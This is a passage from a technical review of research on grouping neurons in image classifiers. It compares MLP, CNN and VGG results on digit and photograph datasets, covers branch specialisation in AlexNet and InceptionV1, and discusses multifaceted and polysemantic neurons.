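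However, removing the CNN's groups tended to reduce accuracy more than chance would predict, with Fisher statistics of 1.10 to 1.73, and three of the four groupings passed this test. The clustering found channels that mattered to the network, but one image could not excite them together unusually well.

### Coherence with respect to class

Softmax entropy gave a weaker result for the MLP. Three groupings reached the cut-off of 0.025, but only the layer-wise groups based on weights also had an effect measure clearly below 1. Compared with the controls, entropy was about 13 per cent lower for images from these groups and about 23 per cent higher for images from the network-wide groups based on weights.

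None of the CNN's groupings passed the entropy test, although its layer-wise groups based on correlations had entropies about 6 per cent below their controls'. Strong activation can reduce entropy by itself, but it is unlikely to explain this difference because the groups' visualisation scores were also lower than their controls'.

The class range also gave no significant result for either network. Its effect measures were 0.65 to 0.70 in the MLP and 0.53 to 0.64 in the CNN, which seems to mean that removing a true subcluster affected the ten digits much more evenly than removing random neurons did. The formula for the effect measure may explain part of this difference. If a true subcluster's class range were equally likely to be zero or twice the controls' mean, it would equal that mean on average, but its effect measure would be either 0 or 1.33, for an average of 0.67. The effect measure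 tends to fall below 1 for any quantity that varies widely between groups. The MLP's Fisher statistics for class range were close to chance, at 0.91 to 1.03, which also suggests that the low effect measures are partly an artefact. Visualisation scores have much smaller standard errors than class ranges, so the formula probably has little effect on them.

### Two digits in one image

If the MLP's groups are coherent, it is mostly with respect to something other than class. That something is hard to guess on ordinary digits, so Hod and colleagues illustrated coherence with a task whose parts are known in advance. For each image in their halves-MNIST dataset, they picked two digits at random, squeezed each to half its width and put them side by side. The label is the last digit of the two digits' sum, so a 7 beside a 6 has the label 3.

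A network needs both digits to solve this task. If the left digit is a 7, the label can still be anything from 0 to 9, depending on the right digit. Recognising each digit is therefore a necessary sub-task, and the two sub-tasks use different pixels. The architecture does not separate them, because every first-layer neuron takes input from the whole image.

Hod and colleagues also show that an MLP can do the addition. Suppose ten neurons represent the possible left digits and ten the possible right digits, and the neuron for each digit present has the value 1 while the others have the value 0. The next layer needs one neuron for each of the 100 pairs, with weights of 1 from its two digits and a bias of −1. If both digits are present, the neuron's total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is present, the total is 0, and if neither is, ReLU replaces −1 with 0. Each pair neuron then connects to the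 correct label. A layer of 256 neurons is more than large enough for this.

The pair neurons must combine the two halves, so any separation between left and right in such a network would have to occur earlier. Hod and colleagues looked for it in the first layer.

### Pictures made from correlations

For this example, they adapted a method from Watanabe (2018), *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, instead of using activation maximisation. The method makes a picture from a network's responses to real images. For each neuron, they computed the Spearman correlation, over the test images, between each pixel's brightness and the neuron's activation before ReLU. These correlations, arranged by pixel position, form a picture of the neuron. A pixel with a correlation near zero has little consistent relation to the neuron's response.

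The researchers made a picture of a group by aligning the signs of its neurons' pictures and then averaging them. Without this alignment, positive and negative correlations would partly cancel. Suppose three neurons have correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6 with one pixel and none with any other. Their plain average at that pixel is 0.1, but reversing the sign of the third raises it to 0.5.

The alignment algorithm goes through the neurons in a group and computes the cosine of the angle between each neuron's picture and every other picture in the group. The cosine is 1 for pictures with the same pattern and −1 for exact opposites. If a neuron's cosines add up to less than zero, the algorithm reverses the sign of its picture. In the example, the first two neurons each have a sum of 1 − 1 = 0 and keep their signs, while the third has a sum of −2 and changes sign. Hod and colleagues made 20 passes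 through each group.

Watanabe justifies the reversal by treating two neurons as having the same role if their correlations differ only in sign. The finished picture therefore shows which pixels a group is related to, but not whether bright pixels raise or lower any particular neuron's activation.

On halves-MNIST, the visualisations of almost all first-layer subclusters were concentrated in one half of the image. For comparison, the researchers visualised four random subclusters for each true one, using the same brightness scale for all five. The true subclusters showed the strongest preference for one side under all four ways of grouping. The researchers made this comparison by eye and did not report a p value.

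Correlation pictures are easy to interpret in halves-MNIST because the two digits are chosen independently. In an ordinary MNIST image, all the bright pixels belong to one digit, so pixels on the left are correlated with pixels on the right. A neuron connected only to the left half could therefore still correlate strongly with pixels on the right. In halves-MNIST, the brightness of one half is nearly independent of the other, so if a neuron uses only the left half, its picture will be nearly blank on the right.

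The clustering has an advantage on this task, though, because the MLP's graph includes the input pixels, and a first-layer neuron's links to those pixels help to decide its group. For groups based on correlations, these links are the squares of nearly the same numbers that make up the pictures, although the two sets of numbers are calculated on different images. The example shows that the method can recover a division between left and right, but it is not an independent test of whether the groups are coherent.

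Averaging can also make a group look more one-sided than its neurons are. Suppose one neuron has correlations of 0.5 with a left pixel and 0.4 with a right pixel, and another has 0.5 and −0.4. The cosine between them is positive, so the algorithm doesn't flip either neuron's sign. The average is then 0.5 on the left and 0 on the right, so the group's picture is one-sided even though both neurons respond to both pixels. Pictures of the individual neurons would show whether this happened.

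Watanabe's own experiment on ordinary MNIST shows that the picture for a group of neurons can be a poor guide to the class that the group is most related to. He correlated each hidden neuron with the pixels and the ten outputs, then grouped neurons with similar correlations. One group correlated positively with dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and with the output for 6. Another group used an area shaped like a 9, but its strongest correlation was with the output for 2. Watanabe did not compare his groups with random ones, and his pictures show the same correlations he used to form the groups.

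For CNNs, Filan used a version of the two-image task that puts each image in its own colour channel. This suits a CNN better than halves-MNIST because a filter that moves across the whole image cannot easily specialise in one side, but can weight one colour channel more than the other. The networks were somewhat more clusterable when the two images could differ in class. This is evidence about how their weights divide, but it does not show that the resulting groups are coherent.

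### Why the two designs might differ

Hod and colleagues do not explain why the MLP's groups scored above their controls on ordinary MNIST while the CNN's did not. Several explanations are plausible, but their experiments test none of them.

The CNN's shared filters could be responsible. MNIST digits are centred, so a group of MLP neurons can specialise in a region, such as the loop at the top of a 9. A CNN channel applies the same filter everywhere, so a group of channels can be coherent only in the patterns it detects. However, shared filters alone cannot explain the result, because some VGG networks, which are also convolutional, had groups that scored far above their controls.

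Group size is a more promising explanation. If 16 clusters divided each layer evenly, a group would have 16 neurons in the MLP and only four in the CNN. For linear neurons of equal scale, complete coherence can raise the score fourfold in a group of 16 but only twofold in a group of four, so coherent groups would stand out less in the CNN. Training MLPs with 64 neurons per layer would show whether group size matters.

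Differences in scale between neurons, unlike small group sizes, might explain why the CNN's correlation-based groups scored below random ones. The test leaves out any cluster with a single neuron, but its random groups can include that neuron. Suppose four of a layer's 64 channels are three times as active as the rest and each ends up alone in a cluster. If a group's score were the sum of its neurons' activations, the remaining true subclusters would score about 11 per cent less than random groups of the same size, whatever their coherence.

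The correlation graph may also work less well for channels than for single neurons, because it uses only each channel's total activation. A digit drawn with a thick pen could raise the totals of channels that respond to different strokes, and the clustering might then group those channels together. But the correlation graphs for the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 used the same totals, and the resulting groups did well, so the problem would have to be specific to digits or to small networks.

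For the groups based on weights, the CNN may have less structure to find. Filan tried to make networks more clusterable by giving each neuron one of ten random tags before training, then strengthening the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakening the others. This worked well in MLPs and much less well in CNNs. The comparison is not quite fair, because he weakened the weights between differently tagged neurons more in the MLPs (multiplying them by 0.6) than in the CNNs (multiplying them by 0.8).

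Hod and colleagues also trained both designs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The MLPs reached accuracies of 88.4 to 89.4 per cent and the CNNs 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. The tables of coherence results do not include these networks, so they do not show whether the gap in coherence between the designs is specific to digits.

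## VGG and branched networks trained on photographs

The small CNN's groups of neurons did no better than chance on digits, but Hod and colleagues got their strongest result with a larger convolutional network. They trained five VGG networks, each with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. Training included weight decay, which keeps weights small, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, and random rotations, shifts and flips of the images. The trained networks classified 82.8 to 86.6 per cent of the test images correctly.

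The table shows the visualisation score results for these networks' groups with 16 clusters, as in the main analysis, and with 8 and 12. Each cell gives the Fisher statistic followed by the effect measure.

| Grouping | 8 clusters | 12 clusters | 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, network-wide | 1.87; 1.011 | 1.59; 0.959 | 1.46; 0.871 |
| Weights, layer-wise | 0.83; 0.974 | 0.96; 0.993 | 1.00; 1.013 |
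| Correlations, network-wide | 2.61; 1.345 | 2.60; 1.363 | 2.34; 1.327 |
| Correlations, layer-wise | 2.72; 1.358 | 2.73; 1.364 | 2.67; 1.379 |

With 16 clusters, the correlation-based groups scored roughly twice as high as their random controls. The Fisher statistic of 2.67 is slightly higher than it would be if every group had beaten 18 of its 19 controls. The overlap between this clustering and the score cannot explain so large a lead, because the same overlap exists for the networks trained on digits, where these groups led by at most 5 per cent.

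The layer-wise groups based on weights were indistinguishable from random groups by rank. The network-wide groups based on weights passed the significance test but scored about 23 per cent below their controls on average, so some must have ranked very high and others very low.

Weight decay could produce such a split. It can shrink the weights of channels that the network hardly uses, and a clustering based on weights might then put these weak channels in their own groups. Similarly, Filan and colleagues found that MLPs trained with weight decay sometimes had small groups of neurons that were almost disconnected from the rest of the network. The VGG networks' accuracy results also fit this explanation. Removing a typical network-wide group based on weights reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing random channels, although the effect measure exaggerates such a gap when values vary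 widely.

### Whether all groupings give similar results

Hod and colleagues conclude that all their partitioning methods yield similar results. They had expected groups based on weights alone to be worse, because the weights contain no direct information about how the network responds to images, but they report no clear difference in the Fisher statistics.

The claim is wrong for the visualisation score on CIFAR-10. The Fisher statistics are 2.34 and 2.67 for groups based on correlations, but 1.46 and 1.00 for groups based on weights. The effect measures differ even more, with correlation-based groups scoring twice as high as their controls and weight-based groups at most 3 per cent higher.

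The claim fits the other networks much better. Without CIFAR-10, the average Fisher statistic for the visualisation score is between 1.51 and 1.59 for all four groupings. Including CIFAR-10 widens the range to 1.47–1.79.

Two groupings that perform equally well may still contain different groups. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, upstream methods usually produced groups similar to one another's, and so did downstream methods, but the two families produced quite different groups. For example, two neurons might both respond to fur, while one raises the score for "dog" and the other lowers the score for "truck".

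Changing the number of clusters hardly affected the correlation-based groups, whose effect measures stayed between 1.33 and 1.38. It had more effect on the network-wide groups based on weights, which on average scored about the same as their controls with 8 clusters, about 8 per cent less with 12, and about 23 per cent less with 16. The significance tests fit the researchers' description of their results as generally consistent across these choices, but the weight-based groups' average scores relative to chance do not.

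### VGG-16 and VGG-19 on ImageNet

The next table gives the visualisation-score results for the pretrained VGG-16 and VGG-19, each divided into 32 clusters.

| Grouping | VGG-16: Fisher | VGG-16: effect | VGG-19: Fisher | VGG-19: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, network-wide | 1.72 | 1.043 | 1.91 | 1.061 |
| Weights, layer-wise | 1.90 | 1.076 | 2.23 | 1.099 |
| Correlations, network-wide | 1.82 | 1.066 | 1.87 | 1.046 |
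| Correlations, layer-wise | 1.85 | 1.056 | 2.01 | 1.081 |

All eight results are significant, with the largest p value about 6 in 100 million, but the differences are modest. True subclusters scored about 9 to 16 per cent higher than their controls in VGG-16 and about 10 to 22 per cent higher in VGG-19. A Fisher statistic of 1.9 is roughly what would result if each group scored higher than 16 or 17 of its 19 controls. The random groups' scores must therefore be close together, since a slightly higher score is enough to exceed most of them.

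In both networks, the layer-wise groups based on weights had the largest lead. This lead is better evidence of group coherence than the doubled scores on CIFAR-10, because the clustering did not use the networks' activations and differences in scale don't easily explain a lead on average.

The study reports the effects of removing groups of neurons from its residual network, ResNet-18, but has no visualisation results for it. All four groupings contained more groups that were important for accuracy than chance would predict, although the average group was slightly less important than its controls. For VGG-19, the study has visualisation results but no removal results. The discussion nevertheless claims that both kinds of measurement gave evidence of specialised groups "in each network". The study therefore leaves open whether one image can excite a group of neurons unusually well in a residual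 network, a type that has been far more common than VGG for most of the past decade.

### Little coherence by class

On ImageNet, the groups' pictures were no more closely tied to particular classes than the random groups' pictures were. None of the eight entropy tests passed, and the average entropy was within 2 per cent of the random groups' average in every case.

On CIFAR-10, one of the four groupings passed. Pictures for the layer-wise groups based on correlations had about 13 per cent lower entropy than their controls. However, these groups also had more than twice their controls' visualisation score, and strong activation alone can reduce entropy. The result is therefore weak evidence that the groups specialise by class. Pictures for the network-wide groups based on weights had about 28 per cent higher entropy than those for random groups.

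The class range, which measures how unevenly removing a group affects the classes, was significant in two of 20 tests, both for groups based on weights in the CIFAR-10 networks. The network-wide groups had a Fisher statistic of 2.12 but an effect measure of only 0.41. For both figures to be right, some groups must have had a wider range than most of their controls but a narrower one than the controls' average. This can happen if a few random groups have a very wide range and the rest have almost none. Ties between groups whose removal changes nothing could also distort the ranks, depending on how the program handles them.

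VGG-16 gave a clearer result in the opposite direction. Its Fisher statistics for class range were between 0.49 and 0.70, well below the 0.98 expected by chance. Removing a true subcluster reduced overall accuracy more than removing random neurons did, but affected the classes more evenly. This would be expected if the subclusters detect features that many classes share, such as edges and textures. Class range is a crude measure with 1,000 classes, though, because it uses only the most and least affected classes.

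### What the data can explain

It is hard to tell from these results whether richer images produce more coherent groups. The small CNN failed on digits and every VGG network had some success on photographs, but the network, the data, the number of clusters and the number of trained networks mostly changed together. Only a few comparisons hold any of them fixed.

The MLP and the small CNN used the same digits, number of clusters and number of training runs, so the MLP's better result must be at least partly due to its design, which includes wider layers.

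VGG-16 and VGG-19 were trained on the same photographs and divided into the same number of clusters, and their weights came from the same software package. VGG-19 has three more convolutional layers. Its Fisher statistics were higher than VGG-16's for all four groupings, and its effect measures were higher for three. But there was only one network of each kind, so the difference could easily come from chance variation in training.

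Comparing VGG on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 on ImageNet comes closest to testing the effect of the data, because both networks have the same arrangement of 13 convolutional layers. The lead of the correlation-based groups fell from about 100 per cent or more on CIFAR-10 to between 12 and 14 per cent on ImageNet. The weight-based groups went from a deficit or a negligible lead to a lead of 9 to 16 per cent. If complex data simply made groups more coherent, both kinds of group should have improved.

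The two networks differed in more than their training images. The ImageNet network took larger inputs, was trained with a different recipe and had twice as many clusters. Its visualisations were also optimised with a fuller set of image transformations. The extra clusters probably don't explain the smaller correlation-based lead, because that lead hardly changed between 8 and 16 clusters on CIFAR-10, though the researchers did not try 32 there. The training recipe is a more plausible explanation.

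A researcher could isolate the effect of the dataset by training the same VGG architecture on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, using the same training procedure and number of clusters each time. Training several networks on each dataset would show how much the results vary by chance.

### Near-copies of the same neuron

A group of near-copies of one neuron would get a high visualisation score but reveal little about how the network divides up its work. This is a particular concern for the CIFAR-10 networks because they were trained with dropout. Any neuron may be switched off during training, so the network benefits from having the same information in several of them.

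Hod and colleagues give two arguments that near-copies are not the whole explanation. One is that clustering by correlations should detect copies more readily than clustering by weights, yet the correlation-based groups were not reliably more coherent. This is reasonable for the ImageNet networks, where the two kinds of group scored similarly. It fails for CIFAR-10, where the correlation-based groups scored much higher, as they would if near-copies were responsible.

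Their other argument comes from an additional experiment, in which they trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or weight decay. They report that these networks, which should have fewer near-copies, had more importance and coherence on many measures.

The published results of this experiment contain an error. The paper has one table for the removal of groups and another for visualisations, and the rows for the unregularised networks are identical in both. The figures for the fall in accuracy reappear as the visualisation score, and those for class range reappear as softmax entropy. Eight Fisher statistics and eight effect measures match, along with their standard errors. The two tables report different measurements, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

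The duplicated figures probably belong in the visualisation table and were copied into the removal table by mistake. The duplicated effect measures have standard errors of 0.003 to 0.007. In the regularised CIFAR-10 networks, the standard errors are similar for the visualisation score (0.004 to 0.011) but much larger for the fall in accuracy (0.030 to 0.066). The other duplicated column, with standard errors of 0.010 to 0.015, also looks more like entropy than class range.

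If so, they give the following comparison for the visualisation score.

| Grouping | Regularised: Fisher | Regularised: effect | Unregularised: Fisher | Unregularised: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, network-wide | 1.46 | 0.871 | 1.27 | 1.033 |
| Weights, layer-wise | 1.00 | 1.013 | 0.94 | 0.994 |
| Correlations, network-wide | 2.34 | 1.327 | 1.48 | 1.032 |
| Correlations, layer-wise | 2.67 | 1.379 | 1.76 | 1.049 |

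Without regularisation, all four Fisher statistics are lower, and the correlation-based groups' lead over their controls falls from about 100 per cent or more to between 7 and 10 per cent. This supports the objection more than the reply, because it suggests that most of the doubling depended on dropout and weight decay, quite possibly through near-copies. But regularisation does not explain the whole lead, since a small one remains without it.

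If the figures actually belong in the removal table, there are no visualisation results for the unregularised networks, so the experiment cannot resolve the objection for the visualisation score.

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* gives independent evidence that dropout matters. It measures modularity, which is high when neurons in the same cluster are more similar to one another than expected by chance. Dropout greatly increased modularity, while other ways of regularising the weights had smaller effects.

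Dropout might also explain why the correlation-based lead was so much smaller on ImageNet. The original VGG recipe for ImageNet used dropout only in the fully connected layers, which the clustering leaves out, while the CIFAR-10 recipe set a dropout rate for each layer. If so, the doubled scores came mostly from the training method rather than the small size of the photographs. Without regularisation, the lead on CIFAR-10 was 7 to 10 per cent, close to the 12 to 14 per cent on ImageNet.

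A more direct test would keep only one neuron from each set of near-copies and recalculate the scores. Any remaining lead would have to come from neurons that detect different but related things.

### Which networks divide cleanly

The weight-based groups, by contrast, did best in the MLP and the ImageNet networks, whose weights also divide most cleanly into clusters, at least relative to shuffled versions of the same networks.

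Filan and colleagues measured this with the n-cut, using 12 clusters. Dividing their version of the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of it. The next table shows these shares, calculated from their results, beside the visualisation-score lead of the layer-wise groups based on weights. The networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10 have the same designs as those of Hod and colleagues but may not be the same trained networks.

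| Network | Strength leaving clusters | After shuffling the weights | Groups' lead over controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5% |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 89.1% | 88.9% | 1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.7% | 3% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% | 16% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 61.1% | 63.8% | 22% |

The groups' Fisher statistics were significant in the three networks that divide more cleanly than their shuffled versions, but not in the other two. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, and the same differences in design and training complicate this comparison. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the algorithm can find little structure in weights that aren't clustered.

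Even in the networks that divide most cleanly, the clusters are strongly connected to each other. In VGG-16, about two thirds of the average cluster's connection strength goes to other clusters, and shuffling the weights raises that share by only about three percentage points.

Filan and colleagues also tested three residual networks and Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. The share of strength leaving clusters was about 66 per cent in ResNet-18, 34 per cent in ResNet-50 and 24 per cent in Inception-V3. Shuffling the weights of ResNet-50 or Inception-V3 raised the share by less than one percentage point, so their low values come mainly from which layers the design connects. The researchers attribute Inception-V3's low value to its modular architecture of parallel branches.

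### Groups fixed by the wiring

The neurons in a branch already form a group, so researchers don't need to cluster them. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examined what the neurons in such branches detect, identifying the features mainly by looking at individual neurons.

Their earliest example is AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors, and the branches exchanged no information until after the second layer. Although nobody assigned the branches different functions, one branch of the first layer developed black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at particular angles, and the other developed detectors of broad patches of colour. Feature visualisations showed that the division continued in the second layer.

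Voss and colleagues propose that a feedback loop makes the branches differ. If the first layer of a branch happens to contain slightly more colour detectors, the second layer can most easily build features from colour. Training then favours first-layer neurons that supply more colour information, and the difference between the branches grows.

InceptionV1 has nine blocks of four branches each. In one layer, the branch with 5 by 5 filters has only 32 of the 256 neurons, but it contains all nine that distinguish colour from black and white. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 100 million. In the next layer, the 5 by 5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons and contains all 30 that detect curves and related shapes. The probability of this happening at random is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

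The researchers chose these examples because they were striking and sorted the neurons into types by hand, so the probabilities do not come from a planned test. The probabilities are still too small to be explained by choosing the best of a few dozen branches. The hand sorting is a greater concern if the people doing it knew which branch each neuron came from.

Filter size is another possible explanation, because larger filters may be better at detecting curves. Voss and colleagues consider this but respond that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features. If size alone were responsible, the earlier layer's curve detectors should also be in its 5 by 5 branch, and they are not. This argument is persuasive for these two layers, but a network whose branches all had the same filter size would be a better test. AlexNet comes close, since its two first-layer branches have filters of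 the same size.

The division between colour and black and white also appears in retrained versions of AlexNet and in other architectures trained with their first layers split in two. It appears whether the training images come from ImageNet or from Places, a dataset of scene photographs. This is a cleaner comparison of datasets than any in the study of VGG, because the architecture stays the same while the images change. However, both datasets contain natural photographs, so the result may not extend to digits or drawings.

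Branches might create this division, or they might only make visible one that already exists in ordinary networks. To find out, the researchers took versions of InceptionV1 whose first two convolutional layers have no branches and applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between them. This method finds the main ways in which the neurons' connections differ. The largest difference was between colour and black-and-white neurons, and the second largest seemed to be between fine and coarse patterns. The results were similar for networks trained on ImageNet and on Places.

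The second difference suggested that the branches of a network with more branches would also specialise by how fine their patterns were. In a small network with four branches in its first layer, one branch specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, one in medium patterns that were mostly black and white, one in medium colour patterns and one in coarse colour patterns. This is some of the best evidence in the article because the prediction came before the test, although it comes from a single network.

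These groups share colours, curves and levels of detail, none of which is specific to one class. That agrees with the VGG results, where one image could activate a whole group without indicating a particular label. The evidence is much weaker for deeper layers. In the later layers of AlexNet, the researchers saw what looked like dozens of small clusters assigned to one branch or the other, but could not rule out that they were seeing patterns in noise. They also report that the blocks of very deep residual networks, such as ResNet-152, specialise like branches, but give no counts.

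### Training a network to form groups

Researchers can also encourage a network to form separate groups during training. Golechha and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, reported that this produced clusters with smaller, disjoint circuits (parts of a network that perform particular tasks) for the CIFAR-10 labels. Their longer follow-up, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, also compared these networks with ordinary ones and reached a less favourable conclusion.

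The method divides the neurons on either side of a weight matrix into clusters and calculates

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

With k equal clusters and no structure, C is about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two clusters gave a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The researchers then trained networks to classify images and raise C at the same time. They assigned neurons arbitrarily to four equal clusters, because choosing the initial clusters more carefully gave no lasting advantage.

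They tested whether each cluster was sufficient for recognising each class by switching off the other three and measuring accuracy. To test whether a cluster was necessary, they switched off only that cluster. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another mainly recognised ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

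The clusters in ordinary networks also specialised by class, and the researchers conclude that training for separate clusters did not increase specialisation. They found no benefit in language models either. In one model trained on chemistry questions, neither version's clusters specialised by question type, and the version trained for separate clusters was less accurate.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the lack of class coherence in the VGG networks, because the two studies tested different things. Even an arbitrarily chosen quarter of a layer's neurons is likely to matter more for some classes than for others. Hod and colleagues compared each group with random groups, so they did not count this unevenness as specialisation.

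Training for separate clusters made the circuits smaller. For each class, the researchers removed the connections it did not need and counted the remaining parameters. On average, circuits in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had about 61 per cent more parameters than those in the networks trained for clusters. The weakened connections between clusters cannot account for this difference directly, because they made up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters.

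It is not obvious why AlexNet's branches specialised so clearly when these clusters did not. One possible reason is that AlexNet's branches continue through two layers, which allows the proposed feedback loop to operate, while the clusters in this study divide single weight matrices. The researchers suspect that they looked for specialisation at the wrong scale. They also measured it by class, so they might have missed clusters that specialised in colour or curves, and made no visualisations that could have revealed such clusters.

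In all these studies, nobody knows in advance which neurons in a photograph classifier belong together. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic networks with known circuits. Its method breaks each layer's weights into simple components, links components whose importance rises and falls together across inputs, and applies spectral clustering to the resulting graph. The method recovered the known circuits, which shows that clustering by correlation can find real mechanisms when they exist. The mechanisms in a photograph classifier may not divide so neatly.

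## Neurons that respond to several kinds of image

A neuron responds to several kinds of image if its top images form two or more input clusters. A single visualisation of such a neuron may show only one of those kinds, or a mixture that no photograph contains. Comparing a group of neurons with random groups does not reveal which neurons in the group respond to several kinds of image.

### Averaging the top images

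The simplest summary of a neuron's top images is their average. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, made such averages for VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with only five convolutional layers. For each neuron they took at most 100 images, all with at least 70 per cent of the neuron's highest activation, and cropped each to the patch that excited the neuron. The average is

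(1/N) Σ wⱼIⱼ,

where Iⱼ is a crop and wⱼ is its activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.

Some of the averages are sharp, showing edges in the first layer and dog faces, cars and flowers in later layers. Others are blurred, which the researchers attribute to variety among the crops.

Blur in the average image does not show how many clusters there are, though. If a neuron responds to dog fur of any colour and direction, its average would be a grey-brown smear even if every crop showed fur. The average for a neuron with two tight clusters might look like two overlaid images.

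Their class selectivity index has a similar weakness. It is (N − M)/(N − 1), where N is the number of top images and M is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of the total activation. If all 100 top images come from one class, the index is 1. If half show digital clocks and half show cauliflowers, M is 2 and the index is still 0.99. For a neuron that responds to dog faces, M might be 50 because the images are spread across many breeds, which gives an index of 0.51. The index therefore rates a neuron with two unrelated clusters as far more selective than one with a single natural cluster.

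### Starting one search from each cluster

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) combines clustering with activation maximisation to visualise output neurons, such as the one for bell peppers. The network is a close variant of AlexNet, whose last three layers are fully connected.

1. Pass the class's roughly 1,300 training images through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the layer before the output.
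2. Reduce these to 50 numbers per image with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar images close together on a plane.
3. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means.
4. In each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the centre.
5. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten averages instead of from noise.

For a hidden neuron, they clustered the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most, using the activations those images produced in the neuron's layer.

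The pictures for bell pepper include a single red pepper, a group of peppers and green peppers on the plant. Those for grocery store include rows of produce, a cashier and the shop front seen from the car park. Two of the grocery store pictures contained so much fruit that the network's top label was "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other.

Ten different pictures are weak evidence that a neuron has ten facets. K-means returns ten clusters for any set of images, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that starting the search from an average image biases it towards that image's colours and layout. Running the search from the same ten average images for an unrelated neuron would show how much of the variety comes from the starting images.

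Their own experiments show that the starting image has a limited influence on the result. They took two photographs from different clusters of a class, made eight intermediate blends and started a search from each. The searches usually produced one facet or the other, such as ostrich heads against the sky or distant ostriches on a plain, and seldom a hybrid. When the two photographs showed a stuffed pepper and a cut pepper, the results looked like whole peppers. The researchers suggest that whole peppers may be so common in the training data that many different starting images lead to them, or that the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers.

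The starting point mattered even less for some hidden neurons in the fully connected layers. One neuron's top 1,000 images include turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The search produced much the same picture from every cluster, and it looks like a turtle wearing goggles. For another neuron, starting points as different as a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog.

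Agreement between searches therefore does not prove input coherence. Someone who saw only the turtles would think the neuron had a single, stable meaning. It might still have one. A method that traces activation back to pixels highlighted the round, goggle-like pattern in all the turtle pictures, and bells, heads and wheels are also round. Nguyen and colleagues lean towards a mixture of concepts with one dominant facet, but they could not settle the question.

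Neurons in the first two convolutional layers showed no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. The examples were picked by hand, so they show that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

### Rewarding difference

The diversity term of Olah and colleagues, which rewards differences between several images, looks for facets without using any photographs. To compare two images, it uses a Gram matrix G for each, calculated in one layer of the network. The entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations, summed over all positions. The matrix thus records which channels are active together but not where, so moving a patch of fur across the image does not count as a difference. The search maximises

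Σ h(xₐ) − λ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where h is the neuron's activation, the second sum covers pairs of images and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Unlike clustering, the diversity term can find facets that don't occur in the chosen photographs. It can also introduce unrelated objects, and comparing how strongly the images activate the neuron is one safeguard against this. If the second image activates the neuron far less than the first, the diversity term probably accounts for much of the visual difference between them.

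### Facets and unrelated concepts

Some neurons respond to different facets of one concept, such as a pepper on the plant and a pepper on a chopping board, while polysemantic neurons respond to things with no evident connection. In both cases, the images that activate the neuron most strongly fall into several clusters, so counting clusters cannot distinguish the two kinds.

The number of clusters also depends on how finely the researcher divides the images. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the classifier Inception-V3 that responds to underwater scenes. Its top images split into scuba divers and general scenes, such as coral, when the threshold for separating clusters is low, but form one cluster when it is higher. The researchers treat the two groups as related directions rather than entirely different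 concepts.

The opposite problem arises when images look unrelated but share an abstract feature. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found a neuron whose top images include toy windmills and dogs. It seems to respond to the triangular shapes of the sails and ears. When they measured the images' similarity with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the windmills and dogs formed separate clusters. A score based on CLIP would therefore count this neuron as polysemantic, though it may detect just one feature.

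Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined polysemantic neurons by how the network produces their responses. For a neuron that matters to two classes, they calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to its activation, averaged over the images of each class. They called the neuron polysemantic for those classes if the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists of contributions was below 0.5.

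This method would classify the triangle detector as a single feature if windmills and dog ears excited it through the same earlier neurons. It could also misclassify facets. For example, a pepper neuron might receive input for red and green peppers through different colour detectors, so the similarity could fall below 0.5 even though the concept is the same.

### A neuron with two equal clusters

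A simplified neuron shows why one search can return a single facet while another returns a blend. Suppose the neuron adds the outputs of two detectors in the layer below, one for cat faces and one for cars. Each detector's output is ReLU(m − b), where m is the dot product of the image with the detector's pattern and b is a threshold. The patterns are perpendicular, and the patterns and images all have length 1.

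Each photograph shows either a cat or a car. A cat photograph has m = 1 for the cat detector and 0 for the car detector, and a car photograph has the reverse, so both produce an activation of 1 − b. The neuron's top images therefore form two equal clusters. An image that mixes the two patterns equally has m = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for each detector, and its activation is 2(0.71 − b), or zero if b is above 0.71.

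| Threshold b | Cat or car alone | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
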